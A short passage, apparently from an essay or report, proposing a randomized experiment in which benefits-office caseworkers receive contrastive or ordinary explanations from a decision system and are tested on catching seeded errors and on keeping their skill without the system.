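A benefits office could run a more relevant experiment with its own staff. It would randomly assign caseworkers to receive contrastive or ordinary explanations. It would also mix past claims with known errors into their normal work, without letting those claims affect anyone's benefits. Some of the errors should surprise a caseworker, and others should look routine. The office would count how many errors each group catches and how many good decisions each group overturns. After a few months, it could have both groups decide some claims without the system, to see which group had kept more skill.
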